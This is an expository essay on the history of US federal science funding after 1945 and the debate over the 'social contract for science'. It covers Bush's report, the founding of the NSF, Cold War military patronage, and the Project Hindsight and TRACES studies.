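# The social contract for science and its renegotiation after the Cold War

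## How the United States came to fund university science after 1945

Writers on science policy later gave the name "social contract for science" to an understanding between the United States government and the country's scientists. The government would pay for research, much of it in universities, and leave scientists largely free to choose their problems and judge each other's work. In return, the public would eventually get better medicine, a stronger defence and more jobs. The arrangement took shape over about ten years, from the mobilisation of science for the Second World War to the founding of the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950. It came out of a long argument over who should control the money. Vannevar Bush usually gets the credit for the arrangement, but he lost several of the points he cared about most.

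### Before and during the war

University research before 1940 was small, and the federal government paid for little of it. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, estimated that colleges and universities spent $31 million on research in 1940, against $240 million in industry and $69 million in the government's own agencies. Industry and government spent nearly all of their research money on practical problems. Universities relied on endowments, foundation grants, state appropriations and some company money. The federal government had supported research at the agricultural colleges for decades, but it had no agency to fund basic science in universities generally. McNutt and Crow, writing in 2020 as the heads of the National Academy of Sciences and Arizona State University, guess that fewer than 20 universities then did world-class work in several sciences.

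A committee that advised Bush, led by Isaiah Bowman of Johns Hopkins University, examined research spending. For each dollar of a researcher's salary, a typical university science department spent 15 or 20 cents on apparatus, materials and technical help, while most of the industrial laboratories in a similar survey spent between one and three dollars.

Within three years, the war greatly increased federal funding of university research. Bush, an electrical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian body that organised research for the military. In 1943–44 OSRD alone contracted for $90 million of research in universities, which had spent $28 million on research from all sources in 1938. OSRD left most scientists in their civilian institutions and contracted with those institutions, paying actual costs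 without profit, under wartime powers that relaxed the usual rules on government contracts and accounts. In *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995), the historian Kevles credits OSRD's scientists with microwave radar, proximity fuses and solid-fuel rockets, and its medical committee with the development of penicillin.

OSRD also chose the problems, kept them narrow and stopped research groups from learning about each other's work. Bush thought such control was tolerable only in war, and he wanted the government to keep funding research through contracts without directing it.

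### Bush's argument

President Roosevelt asked Bush in November 1944 how the wartime experience could serve the country in peace. According to Kevles, Bush had persuaded him to ask, partly to head off a rival plan in the Senate. Roosevelt had died by the time Bush's report was ready in July 1945, so it went to Harry Truman.

Bush's report depends on a distinction between basic and applied research. Basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends" and produces general understanding, as when physicists studied the atomic nucleus in the 1930s. Applied research aims to meet a stated practical need, such as the wartime need for better anti-malarial drugs. Bowman's committee, whose report Bush printed as an appendix, admitted that the boundary was blurred and added a third class, "background research", for work such as mapping and measuring physical constants.

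Bush argued that health, military security and full employment all depend on a continuing supply of new knowledge. Basic research provides this knowledge, which he called "scientific capital", a fund that later inventors draw on. In his view, companies would not pay for enough basic research because it is "essentially noncommercial", and government departments were under pressure to show results. The United States had long relied on Europe for basic science, but Europe was in ruins. That left the universities, whose private income was no longer keeping up with the cost of research, so he concluded that the federal government would have to pay.

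Bowman's committee estimated that before the war the country spent about $40 million a year on pure research and $227 million on applied research, and that applied spending was growing much faster. The committee also proposed a "perverse law" that, under pressure for quick results, applied research drives out pure research unless somebody deliberately protects it. It argued from experience and rough estimates, which it conceded had a wide margin of error, and did not try to measure the return on each dollar of basic research.

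Readers have usually found the linear model in Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*. In this model, basic research leads to applied research, then to products, then to social benefit. In a textbook version, physicists explore the nucleus out of curiosity, engineers use what they learned to design a reactor, a utility builds one, and households get electricity. Bush did write that new products rest on principles "developed by research in the purest realms of science", but he qualified the claim. He held that some basic research was certain to prove useful but that nobody could predict which, that science helps the nation "only as a member of a team", and that the new agency should look for ways to improve the passage from research to industrial use.

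### Who was to hold the money

Bush proposed a single National Research Foundation to cover the natural sciences, medicine and long-range military research, and to award scholarships. He estimated that supporting research in universities and similar institutes, including some applied work in the public interest, would cost $10 million at first and perhaps $50 million a year after five years. The scholarships would add about $30 million a year once the program reached full size.

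He set down "Five Fundamentals" for it. Funding must be stable over several years. The foundation's leaders must be citizens chosen for their interest in its work and their capacity to promote it. It must fund outside organisations and run no laboratories. Universities and institutes must keep control of their own policy, staff, methods and scope of research. The foundation must answer to the President and Congress.

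The last two are in tension, and the design shows how Bush balanced them. The President would appoint nine unpaid, part-time Members, and the Members would appoint the director. Divisions for medicine, natural science, defence and other fields would sit below them, and the nine would pick the divisions' members after asking the National Academy of Sciences for names. Bowman's committee had wanted to insulate the foundation further by requiring the President to choose its trustees from the Academy's list.

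Bush's medical advisers proposed two forms of grant. A block grant would fund a medical school's research in general for up to ten years, and a committee of the school's own staff would divide the money. A project grant, which they called a grant-in-aid, would fund a specific piece of work or a named investigator. The choice affects scientists' freedom, because a researcher seeking a project grant has to convince the agency rather than colleagues at his own school, and must do it again when the money runs out. Project grants became the normal form after the war. An early example is NSF's first award, $10,300 to the Institute for Cancer Research.

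### Kilgore's alternative

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia and an ally of organised labour, proposed the rival plan. He admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science, but the wartime hearings he held on the mobilisation of technology had convinced him of its importance. As Kevles describes it, Kilgore's legislation would have planned federal research around social purposes such as helping small business, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside. It would have spread at least part of the money geographically, and it would have supported the social sciences, which many people then saw as a way to share the benefits of technology more fairly.

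Kilgore and Bush disagreed about who should direct research as well as how to administer it. Kilgore thought that elected government should decide what research was for, since the public was paying. Bush thought that scientists would find more if they followed their own questions, that the money should go to the best of them wherever they worked, and that private enterprise would turn the results into goods.

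Kevles draws the contrast a little too sharply in places. He writes that Bush's report did not mention geographical distribution, but its chapter on medicine calls for building up weaker schools in regions without strong research. He also reports that Bush regarded the social sciences as shoddy. Bush did leave them out, reading Roosevelt's request as limited to natural science, but he warned that it would be "folly" to expand natural science at their expense. Bush's stated position on political control was also milder than his reputation. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* quotes him telling Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people".

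### The veto and the Act of 1950

The first bill failed over what that responsibility required. In 1947 Congress passed S. 526, which followed Bush's plan and elaborated on it. The President would appoint twenty-four part-time members, who would meet once a year. They would choose nine members as an executive committee, which would meet six times a year and normally appoint the director. Part-time committees would run the divisions.

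Truman refused to sign the bill. In his message of 6 August, Truman (1947) accepted its aim but not its administrative structure, which he said would place vital national policies and large public funds in the hands of "essentially private citizens". He argued that the Constitution makes the President responsible for executing the laws, but the bill would put two layers of part-time boards between him and the director, and he could hold none of them to account.

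Truman also objected that the bill would create conflicts of interest. Most members would come from institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants, so suspicions of favouritism would arise however honest the members were. Bush would have barred anyone in the foundation from drawing pay from a profit-making firm that received money from their division, but he would have let a professor serve even if the professor's university depended on the grants. Truman wanted to use outside scientists as advisers and leave the decisions to full-time officials. He could wait because the bill came with no new appropriation, and the foundation would have had to depend on transfers from other agencies.

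Three weeks later John Steelman, who chaired the President's Scientific Research Board, delivered the administration's own survey, *Science and Public Policy*. He recommended that industry, universities and government together spend at least 1 percent of national income on research and development by 1957, with more weight on basic and medical research. Truman (1947) welcomed the report and repeated his call for a science foundation under "recognized democratic controls". Like Bush, Steelman supported federal funding of basic research, but he treated the foundation as one part of a much larger federal effort that a standing committee of government officials would help coordinate.

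The law took almost three more years. According to a National Science Foundation chronology, the House passed its bill in March 1950 by 247 votes to 126, and Truman signed the final version on 10 May, announcing it from the back of a train in Pocatello, Idaho. Truman (1950) said at the signing that there had never been significant disagreement about the objective, only about the means. His statement fairly describes the quarrel of 1947, though it leaves out Kilgore's original plan. Under the Act, the President appoints both the director and the National Science Board, which sets the foundation's policies.

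Within the new agency, scientists kept much of what Bush had wanted for them, mainly through peer review, in which specialists judge proposals in their own field. A proposal on plant genetics, for instance, goes to geneticists at other universities, who assess whether the idea is good and whether the applicant can carry it out. France Córdova, a later director of NSF, writes in her foreword to the anniversary edition of Bush's report that peer review has been a hallmark of the agency since it began. Reviewers compete for the same funds, so Truman's worry about conflicts applies to them too. NSF addresses it much as he did, by leaving the decisions to its staff, whom the reviewers advise.

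### What Bush lost

Bush had wanted one agency for all of basic science, and losing that mattered more than losing on the appointment of the director. While Congress argued, the National Institutes of Health took over medical research, and the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, took over military research. The National Science Foundation's first budget, which Truman approved before the agency had a board, was $225,000.

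These other bodies were mission agencies, each funding research to serve its own task, whether defence, atomic energy or health. The standard example is the Office of Naval Research, which existed to serve the Navy. In the years before NSF opened, it funded astronomers, botanists, logicians and psychologists as well as nuclear physicists. By Kevles's account, about 90 percent of federal research and development money came to flow through the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission.

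Bush had predicted that basic research would always suffer inside an agency with operations to run, but the evidence of the next fifteen years suggests he was wrong, at least while budgets were rising. The three armed services jointly funded an electronics laboratory at MIT that continued MIT's wartime microwave physics, hoping that new physics would reach engineers sooner. The researchers could regard such work as basic while the sponsor regarded it as preparation for weapons, and a Defense Department directive later described basic research as an integral part of programmes with "specific military aims". Kevles concludes that the system still ran much as Bush had proposed in practice, because the military listened to leading scientists about what was worth studying and gave its grants and contracts to those it judged most capable.

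### The growth of the budget

The sums soon exceeded every figure in Bush's estimates. In the table, the figures for 1940 and 1944 come from Bowman's committee and the rest come from Kevles. They do not form a single series, and none is adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Federal spending | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | $69 million | Government research, without grants to educational institutions |
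| 1944 | $720 million | The same, at the height of the war |
| 1953 | $3.1 billion | Defence research and development only |
| 1957 | $3.9 billion | All federal research and development |
| 1967 | $16.5 billion | All federal research and development |

Most of this money did not go to universities. The largest part of the defence money paid for development, which means turning a prototype into finished equipment. Of the $16.5 billion in 1967, a little over $2 billion was for basic research, though that was still about fifty times what the whole country had spent on pure science before the war.

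The Korean War, which began in 1950, more than quadrupled the defence research budget. Federal research spending jumped again after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A second, much heavier Sputnik went up within a month, and in December an American attempt to launch a satellite burned up at Cape Canaveral. President Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser, James Killian of MIT. The government funded school science laboratories and college students, and in 1958 it set up the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) for civilian space research. Federal research and development spending quadrupled in ten years, and its share of the federal budget rose from about 5 to about 11 percent. Space and medicine grew fastest, so the defence share of this spending fell from three-quarters to just under half. Funding for the National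 Institutes of Health alone grew from $81 million in 1955 to $1.4 billion in 1967.

Kevles calls the quarter-century after the war a golden era for academic scientists, who had the money and a large say in how agencies spent it. He adds that politicians had decided to put national security first, give scientists wide latitude and leave the use of the results to the market, and that they could reverse those decisions.

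Rivalry with the Soviet Union helped justify even very expensive basic research, such as high-energy physics. In 1958 a panel of physicists pointed out that the Soviets planned an accelerator twice as powerful as the best proton machine in the American budget. The next year Eisenhower asked Congress for $100 million to build a two-mile electron accelerator at Stanford. Its sponsors wanted prestige, and they wanted to be prepared in case the research produced something of military value. The physicist Robert Wilson later testified to Congress in support of another large accelerator, the first at Fermilab in Illinois. The government built it even though he said such machines had nothing to do directly with national defence.

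## What the social contract for science was, and whether it existed

Neither Bush nor Steelman called the postwar arrangement a social contract. The phrase became popular around the 1980s, and later writers often take their definition from the Harvard physicist and policy scholar Harvey Brooks. Brooks (1988), in *The Research University*, noted that people had "sometimes" given the name to Bush's report. In his version, scientists promised social benefits and in exchange received "an unusual degree of self-governance and financial support free of strings". The arrangement centred on universities, though other institutions gained some of the same freedom. In 1990 he restated the bargain as "widely diffused benefits to society and the economy" in return for "intellectual autonomy and internal self-governance" for those who took federal money. This version was more accurate because it no longer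 described the funding as free of strings, and federal grants had always come with audits.

David Guston, a political scientist, suggests two precursors of the phrase in his encyclopedia entry *Social Contract for Science*. Don K. Price, a scholar of government and science, wrote in 1954 of a "master contract" under which the government supports scientific institutions, which "yet retain their basic independence". Price based his account on the actual contracts and grants through which federal agencies paid outside institutions for research. In 1977 the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman described an understanding among scientists alone, who uphold shared norms of conduct and "rely on the trustworthiness" of one another. Brooks's definition has Price's structure, but it needs Zuckerman's idea to justify it, because the public can safely leave scientists to govern themselves only if they keep each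 other honest.

Brooks later gave a different origin for the idea, if not the phrase. In a 2000 letter to the Forum section of *Issues in Science and Technology*, he credited Emanuel Piore at the Office of Naval Research and, after him, James Shannon at the National Institutes of Health. If he is right, the bargain grew out of how two agencies ran their grants after Bush lost his fight for a single foundation.

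### The terms

Guston (2000), in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, compared Bush's report with Steelman's. The two men disagreed about how to organise and pay for research, but Guston finds four elements in common:

- a partnership between the federal government and universities to support basic research
- the integrity of the scientists who receive the money
- the easy translation of research results into economic and other benefits
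- a separation between politics and science, both in institutions and in how people thought about them.

Budgets document the partnership, but Guston's argument depends on beliefs about integrity and easy translation. He thinks officials paid for research without checking because they assumed that scientists were honest and that useful results would follow. Steelman came close to acknowledging this when he wrote that "a great reliance must be placed upon the intelligence, initiative, and integrity" of the scientist. Guston leaves peer review off his list because just after the war there was no general agreement that agencies should use it to distribute research money.

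The philosophers Douglas and Branch (2024), in *The social contract for science and the value-free ideal*, list different terms: the distinction between basic and applied research, the linear model, and a kind of scientific freedom that excused basic researchers from responsibility for what others did with their results. Guston's four elements do not include this exemption from responsibility. Douglas and Branch trace the exemption to a dispute that began in Britain in 1939, when J. D. Bernal argued that scientists should work with governments on public needs. John Baker and Michael Polanyi founded the Society for Freedom in Science to oppose him, and the physicist Percy Bridgman took up their cause in the United States. Bridgman argued in 1947 that finding the truth was hard enough without having to worry about its effects on society.

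Bridgman and his allies had not explained why taxpayers should support people who followed their curiosity and were accountable for nothing. Bush offered a reason by promising eventual benefits. According to Douglas and Branch, the contract combined this promise with the Society's view of freedom, so basic researchers could claim credit for the benefits of their work while applied scientists took responsibility for the harm.

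### Why a patron might rely on trust

Guston explains the contract as a solution to the old problem that researchers know more about their work than the people who pay for it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the government) delegates a task to an agent (the scientists) and cannot fully observe how the agent performs it.

The principal faces two problems, both named after terms from insurance. Adverse selection means choosing the wrong agent. People who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy health insurance, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. In research, peer review addresses this problem. Moral hazard means that the agent behaves badly after the deal because nobody is watching, as when an owner is tempted to burn down a building because it is insured. In research, it covers fraud, carelessness and idleness.

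A small example with invented numbers shows how hard moral hazard is to control. Suppose careful work costs a researcher 20 more than careless or dishonest work, in whatever units measure time and effort. The patron pays the same grant in both cases because it cannot tell them apart. Someone catches cheating with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. Cheating saves the researcher 20 and carries an expected cost of *pF*, so for a researcher who cares only about these costs, honesty pays when

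*pF* ≥ 20.

The penalty has to be at least 200 if *p* is 0.1, and at least 2,000 if *p* is 0.01. But real penalties are limited. If the worst the patron can do is bar the researcher from future grants worth 500 to the researcher, then the researcher does better by being honest only if someone catches at least 4 percent of cheats. When *p* is near zero, no penalty the patron can impose is large enough.

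Most researchers also care about honesty for its own sake. Let *N* be how much cheating would trouble a researcher's conscience, whether or not anyone found out. The condition becomes *pF* + *N* ≥ 20, and when *p* is close to zero, *N* has to make up nearly all of the 20. The patron cannot observe *N* either, so it has to trust researchers. Believers in self-regulation hold that training and professional standards, such as Zuckerman's norms, keep *N* high, and that colleagues who try to build on a false result raise *p* at no cost to the government.

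The patron could instead pay for inspections, which raise *p*, or reward good results directly. Guston's *Understanding the Social Contract for Science* (2000) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that overcoming the agent's advantage in knowledge can be very expensive. Rewards are also hard to set for basic research, which has no market price or clearly defined product. These problems push both sides towards a simple contract without monitoring or incentives, which Guston thinks the United States had. That contract cost little to run, but whether it was wise depended on the size of *N*, which nobody had measured.

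### Parties and promises

The principal-agent analysis explains why trust might have made sense, but it assumes that there were two distinct parties. Douglas and Branch, who accept that a tacit agreement existed, ask who could have represented the parties to an explicit one. In *Beyond the Social Contract Myth*, the philosophers Frodeman and Mitcham (2000) reject the idea altogether. They argue that nobody made such an agreement, and that the language of contract treats scientists and citizens as strangers with separate goals, when scientists are citizens who already have obligations to everyone else. They also object that a contract about funding leaves out privately funded science. On human cloning, for example, they think it leads people to ask whether taxpayers should pay for the research, when they should also ask whether cloning is good. They would rather have scientists and the public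 deliberate together about the common good.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette answered them in the 2000 *Forum* that hardly any theorist of the social contract requires an actual signing. Someone who accepts another person's friendship, for example, takes on an obligation even if neither of them says so. She also thought that appeals to the common good could let a majority impose its view on everyone else. Her reply answers the complaint that nobody signed anything, but defenders of an implicit contract must still show that both sides behaved as though they had obligations to each other, and the evidence for that is thin. In the same *Forum*, Albert Teich, who directed science policy at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, wrote that few people outside the scientific community had heard of the contract, including the members of Congress who voted to fund research.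 Rustum Roy, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had watched academic scientists write proposals for 50 years. When he asked them what they owed the public for its support, he found them bewildered.

The government and the scientific community also seem to have been too divided to keep such a bargain. Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995), follows the two-mile electron accelerator at Stanford from its proposal in April 1957. The physicists asked for $78 million to build it and $14 million a year to run it. They applied to the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation at once, because no policy settled which of them should pay. The President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that all three share the cost. The Commission refused, and offered to pay alone if Stanford accepted tight control of spending and the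 White House issued a general policy on high-energy physics. Meanwhile, a group of Midwestern universities annoyed other scientists by lobbying governors and members of Congress for their own machine.

The promises are also hard to identify. Guston describes the scientists' side as "forthcoming but unspecified technological benefits". Stanford's proposal offered little beyond the accelerator's value to physics. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had to persuade Congress, justified its accelerators by the need to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. The promise Congress was paying for therefore came from an agency, not from the physicists who would do the work.

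Bush himself had encouraged two readings of the bargain. In *A "Sedative" for Science Policy*, the science policy scholar Pielke (2020) quotes Bush's 1970 memoir, which recalls that with some members of Congress it was "well to avoid the word fundamental and to use basic instead". It was easy to explain to a congressman that physics had been basic to the atomic bomb, while scientists understood the word to mean research without practical ends. Pielke thinks this ambiguity let scientists take public money without having to consider whether society got what it wanted. The ambiguity does not prove that there was no agreement, since many political bargains depend on wording that each side reads in its own way, but it would make the agreement very difficult to enforce.

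### Military money and the freedom of physicists

If scientists had the autonomy that Brooks described, it should show in how they worked. Physics is the hardest test, because so much of its money came from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission. The military provided 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman in the slides for Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020), a lecture at MIT. These figures must count the Atomic Energy Commission as military, since it was the main patron of high-energy physics by the mid-1950s.

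Military money could come with few conditions. According to Physics Today, half of what the Office of Naval Research spent on research and development went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities. Brooks recalled that people praised Piore for getting the admirals to support university scientists whether or not the work mattered to the Navy. Wang found that Stanford's physicists privately preferred the Navy as a patron because it left universities more autonomy, whereas scientists complained of red tape and close management at the Atomic Energy Commission. The Defense Department also paid weapons contractors large overhead fees to support basic research. Douglas and Branch report that in some years of the 1960s these fees put more public money into basic research than the National Science Foundation did.

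Forman and Kevles interpret this history in opposite ways. Forman studied quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, and concluded in 1987 that physicists under military sponsorship had only "the illusion of autonomy". He thought they were "far more used by rather than using American society". Other historians have similarly argued that the alliance with the military distorted physics by drawing attention from fundamental problems to devices. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), replied that physics became more diverse, with particle physics flourishing alongside microelectronics. He argued that most physicists welcomed the change and were not at all unhappy to contribute to national security, especially after the Korean War began.

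Kevles and Forman are partly addressing different questions. Kevles shows that physicists consented, but people can consent to a patron who is steering them. Later research has tested more directly whether physicists were steered. Bromberg's *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in Forman's own field and finds that the scientists who worked on military devices were also pursuing fundamental problems. The historian Benjamin Wilson offered an example that favours Forman when he argued in 2015 that nonlinear optics, a branch of physics, grew out of the hope in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

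In their *Introduction* to a set of essays on Cold War science, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) conclude that federal money, often from the military, made research possible without determining its findings. In one of their examples, researchers on a military-funded project interviewed Soviet refugees and reported that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

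The refugee project is good evidence that a patron could pay for research without controlling its conclusions. It is weaker evidence about the choice of topics, which a patron can strongly influence without giving an order. If an agency can fund ten of thirty good proposals, all on questions the applicants chose freely, and it picks the ten nearest to its own needs, every winner is following their own curiosity and the field still moves toward those needs. The physicists Bromberg studied could therefore have been as free as she found them, and Forman could still be right about physics as a whole. Scientists in this system had real freedom, but only within the range of problems that a defence agency would pay for. That is more freedom than Forman's "illusion" allows, but much less than money "free of strings" would have given them.

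### What counted as a breach

Politicians and scientists could not agree on who had broken the social contract for science, whereas in an ordinary contract each side can tell when the other has broken it. According to Guston's encyclopedia entry, by about 1980 some politicians thought scientists had broken the contract by failing to control misconduct and to produce enough economic benefit. Scientists thought politicians had broken it by meddling. In 1988 Frank Press, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, argued that scientists had kept their side of the contract and that politicians had been less faithful to theirs.

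Neither side could easily prove that the other had broken the supposed contract. It did not specify how much benefit scientists had to deliver or by when, so they could always answer that the benefits were still on the way. Better evidence might have helped, but Douglas and Branch find that nobody has yet systematically studied what public funding of science does for the public good. The contract also set no level of funding, so scientists who lost money could not point to a broken term.

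One can try to infer the contract's terms from disputes over science. "Mohole Moments", an article in the 2026 *Issues in Science and Technology* collection *Perspectives on Science's "Social Contract"*, takes its name from an abandoned 1960s project to drill through the Earth's crust. It argues that spectacular failures of this kind, which bring distrust and funding cuts, reveal what people had tacitly expected of science. The method is reasonable, but the expectations people state after a failure may not be the ones they held when they agreed to pay.

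### The case for keeping the idea

Some writers defend the contract without claiming that anybody agreed to it. Guston uses it as a baseline. A historian can spell out what people assumed just after the war and measure later changes against those assumptions, as political philosophers judge a government against an imagined original agreement. Guston insists that the baseline must come from historical detail, so he went back to Steelman's report as well as Bush's.

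James Savage, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, defended the phrase in the 2000 *Forum* as a bargaining tool. A contract is a deal between equals, so although scientists depend on the government's money and are not its equals, by talking of a contract they could claim some of an equal's rights and resist purely political control of their grants. Savage warned that if scientists gave up the language, the government might use its full power over them instead of entering into Guston's cooperative arrangements.

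Savage's defence works only if people in government recognise the language, which Teich doubted. At least one powerful legislator, George Brown, did. Brown, who chaired the House science committee in the early 1990s, was fond of the phrase, but in 1992 he used it to try to get more out of scientists, asking them for a new contract "based not on demands for autonomy and ever-increasing budgets". Politicians could therefore use the bargaining tool too. Douglas told the journalist Lisa Margonelli, whose *No Longer Free of Strings* (2025) looks back over the debate, that the contract was "a useful myth" because it kept the money coming and protected science from politics, but that it damaged relations between scientists and the public.

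### Rival dates for its end

Even writers who accept that there was a contract disagree about when it ended. Guston cites two other science policy scholars, Bruce Smith and Donald Stokes, whose dates are about 25 years apart.

| Writer | When the contract ended | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith | Late 1960s, with a revival in the 1980s | A decline in research funding |
| Guston | About 1980 | New offices to police misconduct and to license inventions |
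| Stokes | 1990s | Various changes of policy |
| Douglas and Branch | No single date; untenable by the 21st century | Criticism of the linear model, and new duties for scientists to consider the effects of their work |
| Margonelli | Defunct by 2025 | Funding cuts, a shift of money away from universities, and official doubt about scientific findings |

Pielke and Byerly (1998), in *Beyond Basic and Applied*, say that the arrangement "once may have been appropriate" and no longer was, but they give no date.

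The dates differ mainly because each writer treats a different term as the essential one. Smith focuses on funding, while Douglas and Branch put most weight on freedom from responsibility. Guston has the most explicit test, which is whether officials still assumed that research would automatically be honest and useful. He acknowledges much earlier trouble, including inquiries into the loyalty of scientists in the early 1950s, disputes over accountability at the National Institutes of Health, and alarm over genetic research in the 1970s, but he counts these as challenges that the contract survived because officials kept that assumption. They abandoned it around 1980, when what he calls collaborative assurance began.

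Savage thought Guston had overstated the change. Auditors had always checked how scientists spent their grants, agencies had always had missions, and the new misconduct office punished very few people compared with the thousands who held grants. In the earlier example, *p* had never been zero, and the new office may not have raised it much. But Guston's claim is about what officials assumed, and a government that sets up an office to investigate fraud no longer assumes that scientists are honest, even if the office catches few people.

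Guston's date is therefore a good date for the end of trust without checks, but public funding for research that scientists largely choose and judge themselves continued long afterwards. Margonelli cites an analysis showing that federal science funding generally rose between 1980 and 2020, and she describes losses of that support in 2025.

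## Relevance as a condition of funding, 1965 to 1980

Whether research is relevant depends on whose purposes it is judged against. A study of how bats navigate might be useless to a hospital but useful to a navy that builds sonar, and a zoologist might want to do it regardless. Anyone who makes relevance a condition of funding therefore has to settle whose purposes count and who judges whether the research is closely enough connected to them. For about twenty years after the war, the agencies mostly made these decisions themselves and interpreted relevance generously. From the mid-1960s, members of Congress and some of the agencies' own managers wanted firmer answers to both questions.

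The pressure for relevance grew out of a disagreement about what a research grant was. Carroll's *The Implications of President Johnson's Memoranda of September 13 and 14, 1965* describes two views that had developed since the late 1950s. In the first, a grant is a conditional gift from a patron, who lets scientists follow their ideas because the advance of science is itself in the national interest. In the second, a grant is a kind of contract, and the government is a customer entitled to what it paid for. The second view gives the government more reason to ask what the research is for. The two views came into conflict in 1962, when a House subcommittee questioned James Shannon about loose financial controls at the National Institutes of Health. Shannon replied that his grantees were not working for the Institutes but "exploring ideas of their own choosing". The subcommittee's parent committee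 rejected his account of a grant. By 1965, Carroll finds, the case for funding university research rested less on the advance of science, or on one agency's objectives, and more on education, the economy and public benefit.

### Project Hindsight

In July 1965 Harold Brown, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, ordered a study of what the department had gained from its research spending. He wanted to know which ways of managing research led to results that people used, and how much of the improvement in new weapons came from the department's spending on science and technology.

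*Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers compared each of 20 recent weapon systems and other pieces of equipment with an older system that met roughly the same need. The recent systems included the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines, a radar, a night-vision scope and the C-141 transport aircraft. The teams compared the Lance missile, for example, with its predecessor, the Honest John rocket.

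A team first listed the science and technology in the new system that the old one had lacked. It then used files and interviews to trace each item back to what the project called "research or exploratory development events". An event was a novel idea together with the work that first examined or tested it. One component might depend on a single event or on a long chain of them. The teams ignored anything from before the end of the Second World War, which gave them a window of about 20 years. For most systems they could see 100 to 150 contributions in that period, but with about three months per system they could examine only some of them closely. Altogether they documented 710 events.

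Of the 710 events, 91 percent were classed as technology and 9 percent as science. Nearly all the science came from research with a practical need in view. Only two events, or 0.3 percent, came from undirected research, meaning research to extend knowledge with no assigned problem. Sixty-one percent of the events had aimed to meet a specific system requirement. The Defense Department had paid for more than 85 percent of the new science and technology, although it had provided only about $10 billion of the roughly $16 billion the country spent in these areas between 1945 and 1963.

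These figures were awkward for anyone who defended basic research by its results. When a draft circulated in 1966, the National Science Foundation and the White House Office of Science and Technology raised concerns about the return it attributed to basic research. The draft had called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small", but the published version said that recent science had contributed most when the effort was oriented.

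Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, did not claim that basic research was useless. He thought it "hardly likely" that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. He also pointed out that his teams did not count the undirected research that engineers learn as students, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, or the properties of materials that they look up in handbooks. Results of directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, but some results of undirected research took 20 years or more, so many of them would have arrived after the study's window closed.

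One of the project's less famous findings was that a significant number of the important scientific contributions came from people whom their field did not then regard as experts. This is a problem for both central planning and peer review. The teams examined a sample of these cases and found that colleagues had disagreed sharply about the approach that eventually worked. In each case the successful researcher had left the group and found money elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field needs more than one source of funds.

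### TRACES

The National Science Foundation answered with a study of its own, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which it commissioned from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The researchers chose five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, the compounds used in early computer memories
- the video tape recorder
- the oral contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
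- matrix isolation, a way of trapping short-lived molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them.

TRACES set no cutoff date for events, and some of its histories begin in the 1850s. The history of ferrites starts in 1895 with research in crystal chemistry that was not aimed at computing. It continues through magnetic theory, ceramics and telecommunications, with gaps of many years, and activity peaks in the 1930s. It ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers first used the materials commercially.

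The researchers sorted events into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development. Non-mission research, which seeks knowledge without special regard for its application, made up about 70 percent of the events. It peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, earlier than most of what the Hindsight teams could have seen.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
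| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems, each compared with a predecessor | Five innovations, each followed up to its first appearance |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Events with no use in view | 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

The timings in TRACES suggest that the length of the window, the usual explanation for the gap between 0.3 and 70 percent, explains only part of it. Out of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission. About 70 percent of those had happened by 20 years before the innovation, which leaves 21 for the last 20 years. About 38 percent of mission-oriented events had happened by then, so if the other 30 events all followed that timetable, about 19 of them remain. A 20-year window would therefore cut the non-mission share from 70 percent to about half, still more than a hundred times the share in Hindsight.

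The comparison with a predecessor probably matters more. Hindsight did not count anything that the old and new missile had in common, which included most of the physics. The same thing happened in a later study modeled on Hindsight. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, traced 134 events behind the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two missiles, and most of the events came late in development. They warned readers against concluding that basic research was unimportant. They wrote that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory, but that this would not have explained why the Abrams was better than the M-60 it replaced. The TRACES researchers chose new kinds of product, which had less in common with any predecessor, so less was excluded.

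The two studies also classified events differently. The Hindsight teams used detailed definitions, while each TRACES team classified its own events using looser ones, so an experiment on a new magnetic material might count as technology in one study and as non-mission research in the other. The results suited both sponsors, since the Defense Department could show that it bought research efficiently and the Foundation could show that its kind of research was indispensable.

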